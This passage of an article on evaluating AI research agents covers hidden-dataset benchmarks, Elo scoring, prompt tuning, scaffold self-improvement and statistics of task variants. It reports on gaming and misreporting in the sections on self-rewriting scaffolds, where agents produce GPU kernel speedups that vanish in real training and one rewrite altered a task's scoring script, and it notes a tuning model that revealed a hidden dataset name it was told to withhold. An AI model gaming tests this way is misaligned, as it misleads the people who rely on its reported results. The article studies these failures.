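One very hard part explains most of the decline, because a larger combination is more likely to include it. That part could plausibly be the training loop, which the researchers left out of another experiment because the models could not reliably produce three valid versions of it. The 8.3% for three parts is still below the 25% this explanation predicts, so the parts may also have become harder in combination. But there are only four such combinations, and the result comes from few runs.

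In the sweep, every part appears equally often at each level. This avoids a problem in AutoExperiment, where the mix of missing functions changed from level to level. Opening more parts makes the task harder, but the website also reports that the best score across runs rose, because an agent with more parts to change has more ways to improve the algorithm. Success rates alone don't show this improvement.

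### Working code or an empty file

Starting from a working baseline made the tasks much easier. In eight fields whose tasks run quickly, DeepSeek-V3.2 succeeded in 92.4% of runs when it started from working code and 75.4% when it started from empty files. The working code was already a valid solution, so in 7.6% of runs the model made it worse.

The agents that started from working code often stayed close to it, so a high success rate with working code may only mean that they made a few safe changes. Agents that started from an empty file had to write an algorithm, but their scores also depended on whether they could write any version that ran. The two starting points test improving known code separately from writing a new part, although the rest of the program already works in both cases.

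### Elo ratings

The fields measure performance in different units, such as accuracy or game score, so Goldie and colleagues compare agents with Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. Two competitors' results on the same dataset count as a game, which the better result wins. If their ratings are R₁ and R₂, the first competitor's expected score is

E₁ = 1 / (1 + 10^((R₂ − R₁)/400))

After the game, its rating becomes R₁ + K(S₁ − E₁), where S₁ is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a draw and 0 for a loss. K controls how much one game changes the rating.

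Every competitor starts at 1000, and K starts at 32. If two equally rated competitors meet, the winner gains 16 points and the loser drops 16. A competitor 400 points ahead should win about 91% of the time, so it gains 3 points for a win and loses 29 for a defeat. The researchers go through the games 1,000 times in random order, gradually reducing K to 1 so that the ratings settle.

Elo ratings can combine results from different fields without a common unit, but they do not reflect the size of each win, so beating a rival by 0.1% counts as much as doubling its score. The ratings are also relative, with the average fixed at 1000, so adding a strong new agent would lower the others' ratings even if their algorithms had not changed.

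### Why the unedited baseline won

On the meta-test datasets of the full benchmark, the baseline had a rating of 1144, DeepSeek-V3.2 had 998, GPT-OSS 120B had 931 and Devstral2 had 928. The baseline's 146-point lead over DeepSeek-V3.2 means it should win about 70% of their comparisons. With every part open, the lead was 381 points, which means it should win about 90%.

Failed runs are part of the explanation, but they can't explain the whole lead. In a separate experiment on single-part tasks, Goldie and colleagues kept running each model until it had three valid solutions, leaving out a few tasks where this was too difficult:

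| Competitor | Rating on meta-train datasets | Rating on meta-test datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited baseline | 1080 | 1153 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1049 | 998 |
| Devstral2 | 986 | 954 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 885 | 894 |

DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 31 Elo points below the baseline on the datasets it had access to, and the two confidence intervals overlapped. On the hidden datasets, it scored 155 points below the baseline, and the intervals were far apart. An evaluator without the hidden datasets would have concluded that the agent's algorithms were almost as good as the standard ones. Harder datasets alone wouldn't explain the wider gap, because Elo compares competitors on the same dataset.

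The baseline is hard to beat in some ways. It consists of established algorithms, while the agents had to write their own versions in a limited number of actions. Its human developers may also have had an unfair advantage, since they could have tested their methods on datasets that were hidden from the agents. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, for example, the baseline and all 17 environments come from the same software library.

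Still, the agents could have matched the baseline by writing the same standard algorithm, because it fits in the same files. Goldie and colleagues point out that the baselines are often not the best known methods for these datasets. In a single-part task, the rest of the program is the baseline's own code, so a score below the baseline means the agent's part was worse than the standard one.

### Code that fits only the visible datasets

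Many failed runs came from syntax errors. Others came from code that overfit to the meta-train datasets, for example by hard-coding their input size. Such code works throughout the agent's experiments, so the agent gets no warning that it will crash on a hidden dataset with a different input size.

One of the paper's two showcase algorithms has this weakness, although it did very well in the benchmark. The agent designed a network for simple Atari-style games, with one part that detects local patterns on the screen and another that processes the whole screen at once. The code rearranges every observation into a 10-by-10 grid with four layers. This worked on the hidden games, which come from the same collection as the visible ones, but it would crash in an environment such as Ant, where the observations describe a robot's joints.

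The other showcase algorithm is a loss function for language models. The agent borrowed a technique from face recognition and added two terms, one that discourages the model from being too certain and one that encourages certainty. The resulting loss function was close to the best in both the visible and the hidden tests. Goldie and colleagues chose these two examples because they transferred well. Neither was the top performer on the meta-train datasets, and the top performers there generally did not transfer well.

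A hidden dataset is a stronger test of an algorithm when it differs more from the visible ones. The configuration that trains on Ant and Freeway and tests on Pusher and Craftax requires a fairly general algorithm, whereas DiscoBench's own version of the field uses four games from one collection, two visible and two hidden. In the brain speech task, all seven datasets are recordings of the same person listening to different Sherlock Holmes chapters, so an algorithm could pass the test and still fail on another person's recordings.

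### The choices that people still make

DiscoGen generates combinations automatically, but people chose the fields and datasets and divided each program into parts. The configuration file sets which parts the agent can change, so the agent never has to work out which part of an algorithm is holding it back and can't test ideas that require changing a fixed part. These limits make the results easier to interpret, but they leave out much of the choosing and planning that the CRUX agents did badly.

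A badly chosen boundary could also rule out good solutions. Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2026) check for this in the 140 tasks of *MLS-Bench*. Each task lets the agent edit one component of a machine learning system, and the editable area must be just large enough to implement every established strong method. They implement those methods inside it and reject or revise the task if the methods don't reproduce their published performance. They also limit the size of the agent's model so the agent can't win by making it bigger.

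Contamination is also a risk, which Goldie and colleagues describe as only partly solved. DiscoBench's tasks and datasets are now public, although the researchers ran their tests before publication. They plan a private version that uses datasets they have not named. Even a newly generated task draws on well-known datasets such as CIFAR-10, so a model may recall an algorithm that works well on those datasets.

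### Evidence from stronger models

The DiscoBench results cover only open models available by early 2026. Goldie and colleagues propose testing stronger models and scaffolds next. The closest evidence on stronger models comes from two other benchmarks.

In MLS-Bench, Lyu and colleagues tested DeepSeek-V3.2 alongside Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each method had to work in at least three settings, such as different datasets or model sizes. The agents received the complete code of strong human methods, but even the leading models were far from reliably matching them. They were better at adjusting existing methods than at inventing new ones. This suggests that weak models and starting from empty files were not the only reasons DiscoBench's agents struggled. However, the human methods in MLS-Bench include the best that the researchers could reproduce, so they are harder to match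 than DiscoBench's baseline.

Newer models have made clearer progress on existing code. *AI4AI-Bench* (Chi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave agents ten research codebases and four hours to improve the training algorithm in each. The evaluators then ran the submitted code from scratch for up to 12 hours. As in DiscoGen, only the code counts, and any model the agent trained is thrown out.

A score of 0.1 matches the original algorithm, and 1.0 is the best possible value of the metric, such as 100% accuracy. Six systems made 290 attempts, with an average score of 0.166. Claude Opus 5 averaged 0.250, GPT-5.6 Sol 0.191 and Kimi K3 0.174, so all three beat the original code on average. The scale inflates these averages somewhat, because an attempt can score at most 0.1 below the original but up to 0.9 above it. In 124 attempts, or 43%, the agent made the code worse.

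Chi and colleagues also looked at what the agents changed in the 263 submissions with any changes. Of these, 141 adjusted things like training length or settings without changing how the model learns, and their average score was 0.126. The other 122 changed what the model learns from or how it learns, such as the data or the objective, and averaged 0.226. When the agents used more reasoning effort, the share of submissions making these deeper changes rose from 8% to 64%, and the average score rose from 0.094 to 0.196. The agents that attempted deeper changes may also have been more capable in other ways, so the changes may not explain the whole difference in scores.

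These results don't show that current models would beat the baseline in DiscoBench. AI4AI-Bench hides the final evaluation from the agent, but each algorithm only has to work in the codebase where the agent developed it, and some of the practice data comes from the same source as the final test. In DiscoBench, DeepSeek-V3.2's algorithms came close to the baseline on data the model could see and fell well behind only on the hidden datasets. AI4AI-Bench has no equivalent of that hidden-dataset test.

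## Tuning agents on one task or on many

DiscoGen uses hidden datasets to detect algorithms that work only on the data the agent could see. Developers can also overfit the agent itself by tuning its prompt, scaffold or model to a few tasks. Three studies from 2026 tuned research agents on a range of tasks and tested them on new ones, but only the DiscoGen study compared tuning on many tasks with tuning on a few.

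### Thirty revisions of a prompt

Goldie and colleagues used DiscoGen to tune the prompt of an agent built on DeepSeek-V3.2. Claude Sonnet 4.5 revised the prompt 30 times to improve the agent's results on hidden datasets. Before each revision, it received the agent's scores on the visible and hidden datasets, along with the last few prompts and their results.

Goldie and colleagues ran this process four times. In one run, the agent faced the same task throughout. In the other three, DiscoGen drew a new task every six revisions, every three revisions, or every revision, giving 5, 10 and 30 tasks respectively. All the tasks came from ten of DiscoGen's 14 fields. They then tested the four final prompts on DiscoBench, which also covers the four unused fields: multi-agent reinforcement learning, offline reinforcement learning (learning from recorded experience), neural cellular automata, and predicting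 traffic movement.

The table gives the prompts' Elo ratings:

| Tuning tasks | Tuned fields, visible data | Tuned fields, hidden data | Unused fields, visible data | Unused fields, hidden data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 955 | 965 | 979 | 983 |
| 5 | 1063 | 978 | 985 | 994 |
| 10 | 935 | 991 | 1031 | 1000 |
| 30 | 1047 | 1067 | 1005 | 1024 |

On hidden data, the rating rose with every increase in the number of tasks, in both the tuned and the unused fields. In the tuned fields, the 30-task prompt rated 102 points higher than the one-task prompt, so it should win about 64% of the time. In the unused fields, the gap was 41 points, or about 56%. Three-quarters of the rise in the tuned fields came between 10 and 30 tasks, so there is no sign yet that adding tasks stops helping.

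This pattern does not appear in the visible datasets. In the tuned fields, the five-task prompt had the highest rating on visible data, so a developer without hidden datasets would have chosen it, but it had the second-lowest rating on hidden data.

In the fields used for tuning, the 95% confidence intervals of the one-task and 30-task prompts are far apart. In the other fields they overlap, at 954 to 1011 for the one-task prompt and 995 to 1052 for the 30-task prompt. Overlapping intervals don't rule out a real difference, but the gap between the two prompts is only about two standard errors, so the evidence that broad tuning helps in new fields is borderline.

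The intervals also leave out an important source of luck, because each row of the table depends on a single prompt. The one-task prompt came from a reinforcement learning task with simple Atari-style games, and a different task might have produced a much better or worse prompt. Repeating the process with several other single tasks would show how much the choice of task matters.

### From Breakout scores to general advice

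The one-task prompt is full of details about its task. It includes an instruction to improve on Breakout and Freeway, the baseline scores for both games, and a recommendation to use a network with 128 to 192 hidden units. It also includes the name of the hidden game, Asterix, although Claude's instructions forbade revealing hidden datasets. An agent predicting greenhouse gases received the same prompt.

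The five-task prompt gives long instructions on rescaling data for regression, where a model predicts a number. The ten-task prompt focuses on getting code to run and fixing common errors. The 30-task prompt contains mostly general advice, such as testing one change at a time and preferring stable results to high but erratic ones, with separate tips for several fields. But one of its headings still calls reinforcement learning the "current task", a phrase probably left over from a late revision.

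Some of the improvement came from code that worked more often, since the ratings penalise failed runs. Between the one-task and 30-task prompts, the success rate rose from 69.9% to 75.2% in the fields used for tuning and from 65.0% to 72.3% in the other fields.

The ratings compare the four tuned prompts only with one another, so they can't show whether the one-task prompt made the agent worse than it was with no tuning or just helped it less than the others did. In the main DiscoBench test, the same model succeeded in 65.7% of runs without a tuned prompt, but it had more actions available. With the one-task prompt, it succeeded about as often with fewer actions, so the prompt probably didn't make it much worse at producing working code.

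### Training a model on generated environments

Tuning can also change the model's weights. Cai, Saeidi and Behl (2026), in *ML-AutoResearch*, trained small language models on research tasks that GPT-5 had written, in four steps:

1. GPT-5 proposed 1,000 machine learning topics and a dataset for each. A search of the Hugging Face website, which hosts public datasets, confirmed a suitable dataset for most of them, and 914 topics went forward.
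2. GPT-5 wrote the task description, starting code and scoring script, then tried the task. If something broke, it repaired the code or started again. This produced 555 working tasks.
3. GPT-5 attempted each task up to 256 times, which gave about 34,000 usable records of its work. Filtering for quality and length left 17,000.
4. Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters learned to imitate those records.

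GPT-5 never beat the baseline on 195 of the 555 tasks. The filter that worked best kept only attempts that beat the baseline, so the smaller models got no training examples from those 195 tasks.

Cai and colleagues tested the models on other people's benchmarks, running each model three times. On MLGym, a set of machine learning tasks, the overall score rose by 5.7%, 9.1% and 5.9% from the smallest model to the largest. On MLAgentBench, which uses different code and scoring, the changes were larger:

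| Model size | MLAgentBench score before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 0.000 | 0.101 |
| 8 billion | 0.044 | 0.215 |
| 14 billion | 0.126 | 0.420 |

Most of these six gains are only one to two standard errors, but all six are positive. The trained models also did better on a third benchmark, in which the agent adjusts the settings of a small language model's training run.

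The gains are unlikely to come from training tasks that closely copy the test tasks. Cai and colleagues found no eight-word sequence that appeared in both the training and test descriptions. They also measured similarity in meaning on a scale where 1 is identical, and only six of the 555 training tasks scored above 0.6 against any test task. They acknowledge that familiarity with MLGym's format, which the training tasks share, may have helped. That familiarity would explain less of the improvement on MLAgentBench.

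The models seem to have learned better working habits more than better research ideas. Before training, they often repeated the same ineffective edits until they ran out of turns. After training, they usually escaped these loops, and their most common failure was submitting results in the wrong format. Cai and colleagues say that imitation teaches a model to carry out and refine experiments but doesn't directly reward originality.

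The experiments varied the filtering, the length of the records and the base model, but not the number of tasks. Training another model on 17,000 records from only five tasks would show how much the variety of tasks contributed.

### An agent that rewrites its own scaffold

Earlier attempts to tune scaffolds automatically helped little on held-out tasks. Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report a more encouraging result from the company Weco AI in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*. They started with a simplified version of AIDE, the scaffold behind the best MLE-bench agent of 2024, and let another AI agent repeatedly rewrite the scaffold's code for eight days.

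Each new version of the agent attempted the same tasks with the same budget. The tasks covered machine learning, contest-style optimisation problems and scaffold design. The agent received only a public score while working on a task, and whether it replaced the current best version depended on its private score on held-out data. Seven of the 99 proposed rewrites did so, raising the private score from 0.703 to 0.778. A version that Weco's engineers had developed over two years scored 0.749.

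The private score affected which rewrites were accepted. Across this run and two others, about a quarter of the rejected rewrites that received a grade had beaten the current best version on the public score, so selection on public scores alone could have accepted them.

Srikanth and colleagues then tested four versions on benchmarks that had played no part in selection:

| Version | ALE-Bench | MLE-bench | *FML-bench* | WeatherBench 2 |
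|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1536 | 0.678 | 15.0 | 0.262 |
| Rewrite 47 | 1713 | 0.730 | 19.7 | 0.798 |
| Rewrite 85 (final) | 1790 | 0.722 | 19.9 | 0.793 |
| Human-engineered | 1511 | 0.708 | 19.6 | 0.404 |

Both rewrites beat the original everywhere. But ALE-Bench consists of contest optimisation problems, and MLE-bench and *FML-bench* of machine learning tasks, so the tasks in these three are new but of the same kinds as those used to select the rewrites. *FML-bench* also shares an author with the AIDE study, although its framework hides the test data from agents.

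The only new kind of task is WeatherBench 2, in which the agent had to improve the core of a physics-based weather model. Both rewrites found nearly the same large improvement in all three attempts, while the original and human-engineered versions found something comparable at most once each. This is good evidence that the gains carried over to one unfamiliar problem, but one problem isn't enough to tell how they would carry over to others.

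Later rewrites produced smaller gains outside the selection tasks. Between rewrites 47 and 85, the private score kept rising, but only the ALE-Bench result clearly improved. The changes in the other three results were within their margins of error.

Several of the changes were general enough to help on other tasks. The final version switches between five broad strategies instead of always developing its best solution, and it summarises its history instead of putting all of it into every prompt. Shorter prompts let it try more ideas for the same money. Another change was much narrower. It fixed one selection task's scoring script, which had failed every test case whenever a single case crashed. That fix may have raised the private score without making the agent better at research. Srikanth and colleagues say they can't tell which changes produced the gains.

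### Speedups that vanish in real training

An agent selected for high scores might also learn to produce scores that don't reflect real improvement. Srikanth and colleagues tested this on GPU kernels, which were not among the selection tasks. Each agent sped up kernels in an isolated timing test, and the researchers then put the kernels into real training programs for three types of model. They counted a case as reward hacking if the isolated speedup exceeded 1.02x and the kernel either crashed in training or kept less than half of the speedup.

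This happened in 55% of 38 cases for the original agent, 39% for both rewrite 47 and the human-engineered agent, and 32% for the final version. The fall from 55% to 32% is about nine cases, or two standard errors, and the final version's lead over the human-engineered agent is only about three cases.

The "reward hacking" rate can include kernels from an agent that made no attempt to exploit the timing test, because a kernel can also lose its speedup when real training uses it differently. An agent that produced fewer fast kernels would also have a lower rate. Still, almost a third of the final version's cases failed the check, so reporting only isolated timings would overstate its results.

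### Development sets and test sets

Under METR's 2024 guidelines on elicitation (getting a model to perform as well as it can), evaluators tune the agent on a development set of tasks and measure it on a separate test set, so that tuning doesn't inflate the score. Tuning is necessary because an untuned agent may make a model look less capable, and so less dangerous, than it is.

What the evaluator may fix depends on the type of failure:

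| Type of failure | Example | What the evaluator does |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious | A bug cuts off the task instructions | Fixes it, even during the final test |
| Real | The model misunderstands a technical concept | Tries to fix it on the development set, then leaves any that appear in the test |
| Trade-off | The agent checks every step so carefully that it runs out of budget | Either treats it as spurious, or fixes it on the development set and leaves the rest |

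Overfitting is most likely when a change to the prompt involves a trade-off. For example, telling the agent to check less would help on this task but might hurt on one where careful checking matters. The one-task prompt's advice on network size involves the same kind of trade-off.

A development score much higher than the test score may be a sign of overfitting, especially if the agent fails in different ways on the two sets. METR recommends also testing a less heavily tuned agent to see whether the tuning is lowering test performance. DiscoGen's prompt comparison did not include this check. METR called its advice informed guesses and had not yet run a full evaluation this way.

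### Holding out whole kinds of task

With a suite of tasks, the evaluator has to decide what to hold out. New variants of familiar tasks test whether the tuning fits more than the particular cases used. To find out whether it helps with other research, the evaluator has to keep whole kinds of task out of the development set. An invented example shows the difference:

| Tasks | Lightly tuned agent | Heavily tuned agent | Gain |
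|---|---|---|---|
| Variants used for tuning | 50% | 70% | 20 points |
| New variants of the same kinds | 48% | 60% | 12 points |
| Kinds never used for tuning | 40% | 41% | 1 point |

Here, most of the improvement carries over to new variants of a task, but almost none carries over to new kinds of task. An evaluator who tested only on held-out variants would report a gain of 12 points, and readers might wrongly expect the same gain in other fields.

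Deciding what counts as a different kind takes judgement. Two of DiscoGen's four unused fields are forms of reinforcement learning, which is also among the ten tuned fields. The standard program for one of these two, the multi-agent field, uses a version of the same algorithm as one of the tuned fields. The other two unused fields, neural cellular automata and traffic prediction, are probably stronger tests, and separate ratings for each unused field would show whether the benefit extended to them.

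The result can also depend on which kinds of task the evaluator holds out. One solution is to hold out each kind in turn and repeat the tuning. For DiscoGen's 14 fields, with 30 revisions each time, this takes 420 runs before any final testing. Model fees are only about 10 to 50 cents per task with an open model, but the agents' experiments also need GPU time.

### When the variants become training data

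A program that generates endless test tasks can also generate endless training tasks. If a developer trains a model on a million DiscoGen tasks, a new DiscoGen task will be familiar to it, even if that exact combination of parts has never appeared before. We then can't tell from the model's score whether it has become better at research or just more practiced with DiscoGen's code and datasets.

Goldie and colleagues ask developers not to tune agents on DiscoBench, but random sampling will sometimes produce its tasks. DiscoBench includes three of the 900 greenhouse gas tasks. A developer who drew 100,000 training tasks, with every field equally likely, would get one of those three about 24 times and would get near copies much more often.

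The planned private version of DiscoBench would use unnamed datasets, which would stop a model from remembering what works on a particular dataset. But a model could still have practiced writing the editable parts, for example by writing thousands of loss functions for the same program. Developers could also tune their agents to the private scores by submitting many times, so the evaluator would need to limit submissions.

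Unused fields offer better protection, but only until developers use them. Goldie and colleagues held out four fields for their experiment but recommend using all 14 to build the best agent, so an evaluator can't assume that any public field is new to a model. The safest choice is a private field with its own code and data, which the evaluator replaces once developers have had a chance to learn from it.

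That takes much more work than adding a dataset to an existing field. In ML-AutoResearch, GPT-5 turned more than half of the 1,000 topics into working tasks without human help, which suggests that some of this work can be automated. The evaluator would still have to check that the tasks measure something useful, because Cai and colleagues' automatic check confirmed only that each task ran and returned a score.

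## Combining scores across variants and difficulty levels

Running several agents on many variants produces a table of results, with a row for each agent and a column for each variant. Most readers want one number per agent, but different ways of combining the results can rank the agents differently.

*MLE-World* (2026) compares several versions of an agent on 17 MLE-bench competitions, with three attempts at each. The plain version won gold medals in six of its 51 attempts (11.8%), and a version called Fusion won them in three (5.9%). But Fusion's submissions beat 47% of human leaderboard entries on average, compared with 37% for the plain version's. Fusion failed to produce a valid submission twice, and the plain version failed 11 times. The gold rates are based on few medals, and more than half of all the golds in the comparison came from one small competition where fifth place was enough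 for gold.

### Why a pass mark stops separating agents

A medal rate is a pass/fail score that ignores how far each result fell from the bar, so it works best when the agents' results fall near the bar. Suppose an improvement doubles an agent's odds of passing. An agent that passed half the time will now pass 67% of the time, which is easy to detect. An agent that passed 98% of the time will go up to 99%, and one that passed 2% of the time will go up to 4%, which are harder changes to detect.

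Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, re-scored published runs from eight agent benchmarks to see how much the scoring rule matters. Their clearest case is ALE-Bench, which consists of 40 optimisation contests that people had already entered. Every run has a contest score, so they could compare it with any threshold. They split 141 models into 46 released by the end of 2025 and 95 released later, then counted the tiers among each group's top ten. A tier is a set of models whose results are statistically indistinguishable.

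| Scoring rule | Tiers in earlier top ten | Tiers in later top ten | Earlier models with zero on every contest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass at the median human's score | 1 | 1 | 9% |
| Pass at the contest winner's score | 1 | 2 | 89% |
| Pass mark tuned to separate earlier models | 2 | 1 | 0% |
| Partial credit up to the median human, none beyond | 2 | 1 | 0% |
| Six pass marks per contest | 2 | 3 | 0% |
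| Clipped log-ratio | 2 | 3 | 0% |

With the pass mark set at the median human's score, five models passed 39 of the 40 contests and the top ten later models were tied. Nearly half of all runs beat the median human, so the contests could still separate the models, but pass/fail scoring at that level lost these differences. Raising the pass mark to the contest winner's score separated the top ten later models, but 89% of the earlier models then scored zero on every contest, a severe floor effect.

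Setting a separate bar for each contest, at the level half the earlier models reached, didn't help with the later models either. Using six bars per contest did help, because a model that clears four gets more credit than one that clears two. A graded score extends this idea to a continuous scale. With only 40 contests, the evidence for at least two tiers is stronger than the evidence for exactly three.

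### A score with room above the reference

The graded score that Dong and colleagues recommend is

score = log(result / baseline) / log(reference / baseline)

with anything below 0 raised to 0 and anything above 3 cut to 3. An invalid solution scores 0. This is how RE-Bench normalises running times, with a floor and a clip added.

Suppose the baseline is 1 and the reference is 2. A result of 4 scores log 4 / log 2 = 2, because the agent doubled the baseline twice and the reference doubled it once. A result of 1.4 scores about 0.5. A result of 16 would score 4, but the clip reduces it to 3. A result of 0.5 would score −1, but the floor raises it to 0.

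The logarithm follows from two requirements. The score shouldn't depend on the unit of measurement, so it can use only the ratio of the result to the baseline. Successive improvements should also add up, so that doubling the speed twice earns twice as much credit as doubling it once. If f is the credit for a ratio, this means f(xy) = f(x) + f(y), and the only continuous functions with this property are multiples of the logarithm. Dividing log(result / baseline) by log(reference / baseline) gives the reference a score of 1.

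One alternative to a log-ratio score is a linear score like InnovationEval's, which gives the agent's share of the gain from baseline to reference. On ALE-Bench, the top 5% of contests accounted for 79% of the linear score, compared with 11% of the log-ratio score. Scores in one contest ranged over four orders of magnitude, so a linear average mostly reflects which agents did well on a few contests like that one.

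Clipping each task's score at 3 keeps tasks with weak references from dominating the average. In SWE-fficiency, a benchmark about speeding up software, one task's expert solution was only 1.001 times as fast as the original. Without the clip, an agent that doubled the speed would score about 693. With it, no task can add more than 3/n to an average over n tasks. But a speedup of 0.3% would still earn the full 3 points, so Dong and colleagues also recommend excluding tasks whose reference barely beats the baseline. The limit of 3 is a convention, and it affected only 4% of the ALE-Bench runs.

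Logarithms suit quantities such as running time, where a ratio has a clear meaning. Ratios of many Kaggle metrics don't, so the researchers use the linear score with the same floor and clip. The choice of baseline then matters a lot. They use the median human submission, while *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) uses a submission that does nothing useful, such as returning every tweet unchanged. Suppose that in an invented competition, doing nothing scores 0.50, the median human 0.90, a gold medallist 0.95 and the agent 0.92. With the gold medallist as the reference, the agent scores 0.93 from the do-nothing baseline and 0.40 from the median human. Both scores are valid, but they shouldn't be averaged or compared because their baselines differ.

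### Where graded scores did not help

Of the eight benchmarks, five had published continuous results for individual runs. The number of tiers among the top ten shows how well each rule separated the agents:

| Benchmark | Runs above the reference | Pass/fail | Partial credit up to the reference | Graded, with room above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench | 47.8% | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| AlgoTune (faster numerical programs) | 70.6% | 2 | 2 | 3 |
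| SWE-fficiency (seven models only) | 36.3% | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| MLE-bench | 10.8% | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| METR's tasks | 3.7% | 3 | 3 | Not available |

On MLE-bench, medals already separated the leading agents, and the graded score separated them less well because a few extreme values in the Kaggle metrics added noise. On METR's tasks, few runs beat the reference, and the published results stop at the reference, so the researchers couldn't test the full score. Allowing scores above the reference helps mainly when many agents have passed it.

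This seems to conflict with *MLE-World*, which uses leaderboard percentile because medals didn't reflect much of the agents' performance. The difference is probably due to how strong the agents were. The *MLE-World* agents wrote their code with a small model that was too weak to win most gold medals, and they won none in 12 of the 17 competitions. But percentiles can exaggerate small improvements where human scores are close together. In one text competition, raising accuracy from 0.964 to 0.990 moved a submission from the 6th percentile to the 47th.

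Graded scores also can't correct for bad tests. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, agents with adjacent ranks in the top ten were at most 1.4 points apart. Stricter tests rejected 17.7% of the median agent's solutions that the original tests had accepted. This share varied between agents by about 2 points, so the order of adjacent agents was mostly noise.

Evaluators lose little by recording the measurement behind a pass/fail score. Some tests in Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, measure how fast a program runs, compare the time with a threshold, and then discard the time. Dong and colleagues reran 13 such tasks and printed the measurements. On a portfolio optimisation task, every run by three models passed, but Claude Opus 5 had a median speedup of 10.9 times, while the other two had speedups of about 1.3 times. An evaluator who saves these figures can change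 the scoring rule later without paying for new runs.

### More variants or more runs

With any of these scores, the average is uncertain because an agent does better on some variants than others, and better on some runs of the same variant than others. If an evaluator tests k variants with n runs each, the variance of the average is

(variance between variants) / k + (variance between runs) / (kn)

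More variants reduce both terms, while more runs per variant reduce only the second.

In an invented example, an agent's true average differs between variants with a standard deviation of 20 points, and its runs on one variant differ with a standard deviation of 30. The variances are therefore 400 and 900. With 60 runs to spend, the evaluator could divide them in several ways:

| Variants | Runs each | Variance of the average | Standard error |
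|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15 | 100 + 15 = 115 | 10.7 points |
| 12 | 5 | 33.3 + 15 = 48.3 | 7.0 points |
| 20 | 3 | 20 + 15 = 35 | 5.9 points |
| 60 | 1 | 6.7 + 15 = 21.7 | 4.7 points |

The second term is 900/60 in every row, so spreading the runs over more variants always lowers the standard error. With only four variants, even unlimited runs would leave it at 10 points.

*How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026) measured this limit by running 16 models five times on each of 99 short programming problems. Unlimited repeats would have narrowed the typical model's confidence interval by only 14%, because in about 80% of cases a model passed all five runs of a problem or failed all five. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026) found the same limit in a reinforcement learning comparison on 64 test maps. For one method, no number of training runs could give a precision of 5 points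 without more maps.

Research agents probably vary more between runs than models answering short programming questions do, since an early decision can change hours of later work. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran several coding agents ten times each on the same 500 tasks. Each agent's best and worst overall scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites their estimate that detecting a 2-point improvement takes about nine runs, and a 1-point improvement about 36. Averaging over tasks removes much of the noise. In *Accelerate Bench* (2026), which tests agents on speeding up programs, an agent's result on a single task typically varied by 7 to 13 points between runs, but its overall score varied by only 0.6 to 3.9.

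The table above assumes that variants are free. When they aren't, the best number of runs per variant is

n = √[(variance between runs / variance between variants) × (cost of a variant / cost of a run)]

If writing a variant in the invented example costs as much as 16 runs, n is √(2.25 × 16), or 6. A budget worth 220 runs then pays for ten variants with six runs each, giving a standard error of 7.4 points. Twelve variants with one run each would cost nearly as much and give a standard error of 10.4. DiscoGen's variants cost almost nothing to generate, so one run of each is close to ideal for estimating the average. Even then, some repeats are necessary, because an evaluator with one run per variant can't separate variation between variants from variation between runs. An unpublished research project takes months to produce, so it makes sense to run it several times.

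The formula also assumes that the variants are independent. AutoExperiment used about 100 variants at each difficulty level, but they came from four papers. If an agent finds one paper much easier than the others, the effective k is closer to four than to 100. Treating repeats as independent causes a similar error. When Zhou and colleagues pooled a model's 495 runs on 99 problems as if each run were a separate problem, the confidence interval was about half the correct width for a claim about new problems. It was about twice the correct width for a claim about those 99 problems only, because the first term of the formula doesn't apply to such a claim.

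An evaluator comparing two agents should give both the same variants. A variant that is equally hard for both then lowers both averages without changing the gap between them.

### When more tasks don't make a ranking reliable

A fairly small set of tasks can reproduce most of the ranking from a full set. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, analysed about 30,000 runs by 54 models on nine agent benchmarks, in areas such as web browsing, programming and reproducing scientific papers. They drew 15 random tasks from each benchmark, ranked the models on those, and repeated this 500 times. On average, the rankings correlated at 0.93 with the ranking from the full results, at an estimated 82% lower cost. With 30 tasks per benchmark, the correlation was 0.98.

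Fifteen tasks from each of nine benchmarks is 135 tasks, so this result doesn't show that a suite of 15 is enough. Models still moved about four places in the ranking on average, and the leader was the same in 83% of the samples. The smaller sets are drawn from the full results, which guarantees some agreement, and they would reproduce any mistakes in the full ranking.

To find out how far the full ranking itself can be trusted, Hardy and colleagues estimated what share of the variation in scores comes from lasting differences between models. With k tasks and s scaffolds, this reliability is

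M / (M + T/k + S/s + E/(ks))

M is the variance between models. T measures how much the models' relative performance changes from task to task, S measures how much it changes between scaffolds, and E is the remaining variance. Increasing the number of tasks, k, shrinks T/k and E/(ks) but does not change S/s, where s is the number of scaffolds. If M and S are both 1 and the evaluator uses two scaffolds, the reliability can't exceed 1/(1 + 0.5), or about 0.67, even with unlimited tasks.

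On the real benchmarks, an unlimited number of tasks would have raised the reliability of claims about models by at most 0.10. On one web-browsing benchmark, reliability would have risen from 0.148 to 0.153. For rankings of specific model-scaffold combinations, reliability was already between 0.94 and 0.99, because the scaffold is then part of what the evaluator ranks. The estimates of S are rough because each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds.

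Spreading the same number of tasks over all nine benchmarks instead of one raised the estimated reliability from about 0.44 to 0.75. If an evaluator wants to make a claim about research in general, this favours testing research agents on a few variants each of many high-level tasks over hundreds of variants of "make language model training faster".

### The shape behind an average

Even a precise average can hide how agents differ. Here are two invented agents tested at three difficulty levels:

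| Agent | Easy variants | Medium variants | Hard variants | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 50% | 5% | 50% |
| B | 70% | 50% | 30% | 50% |

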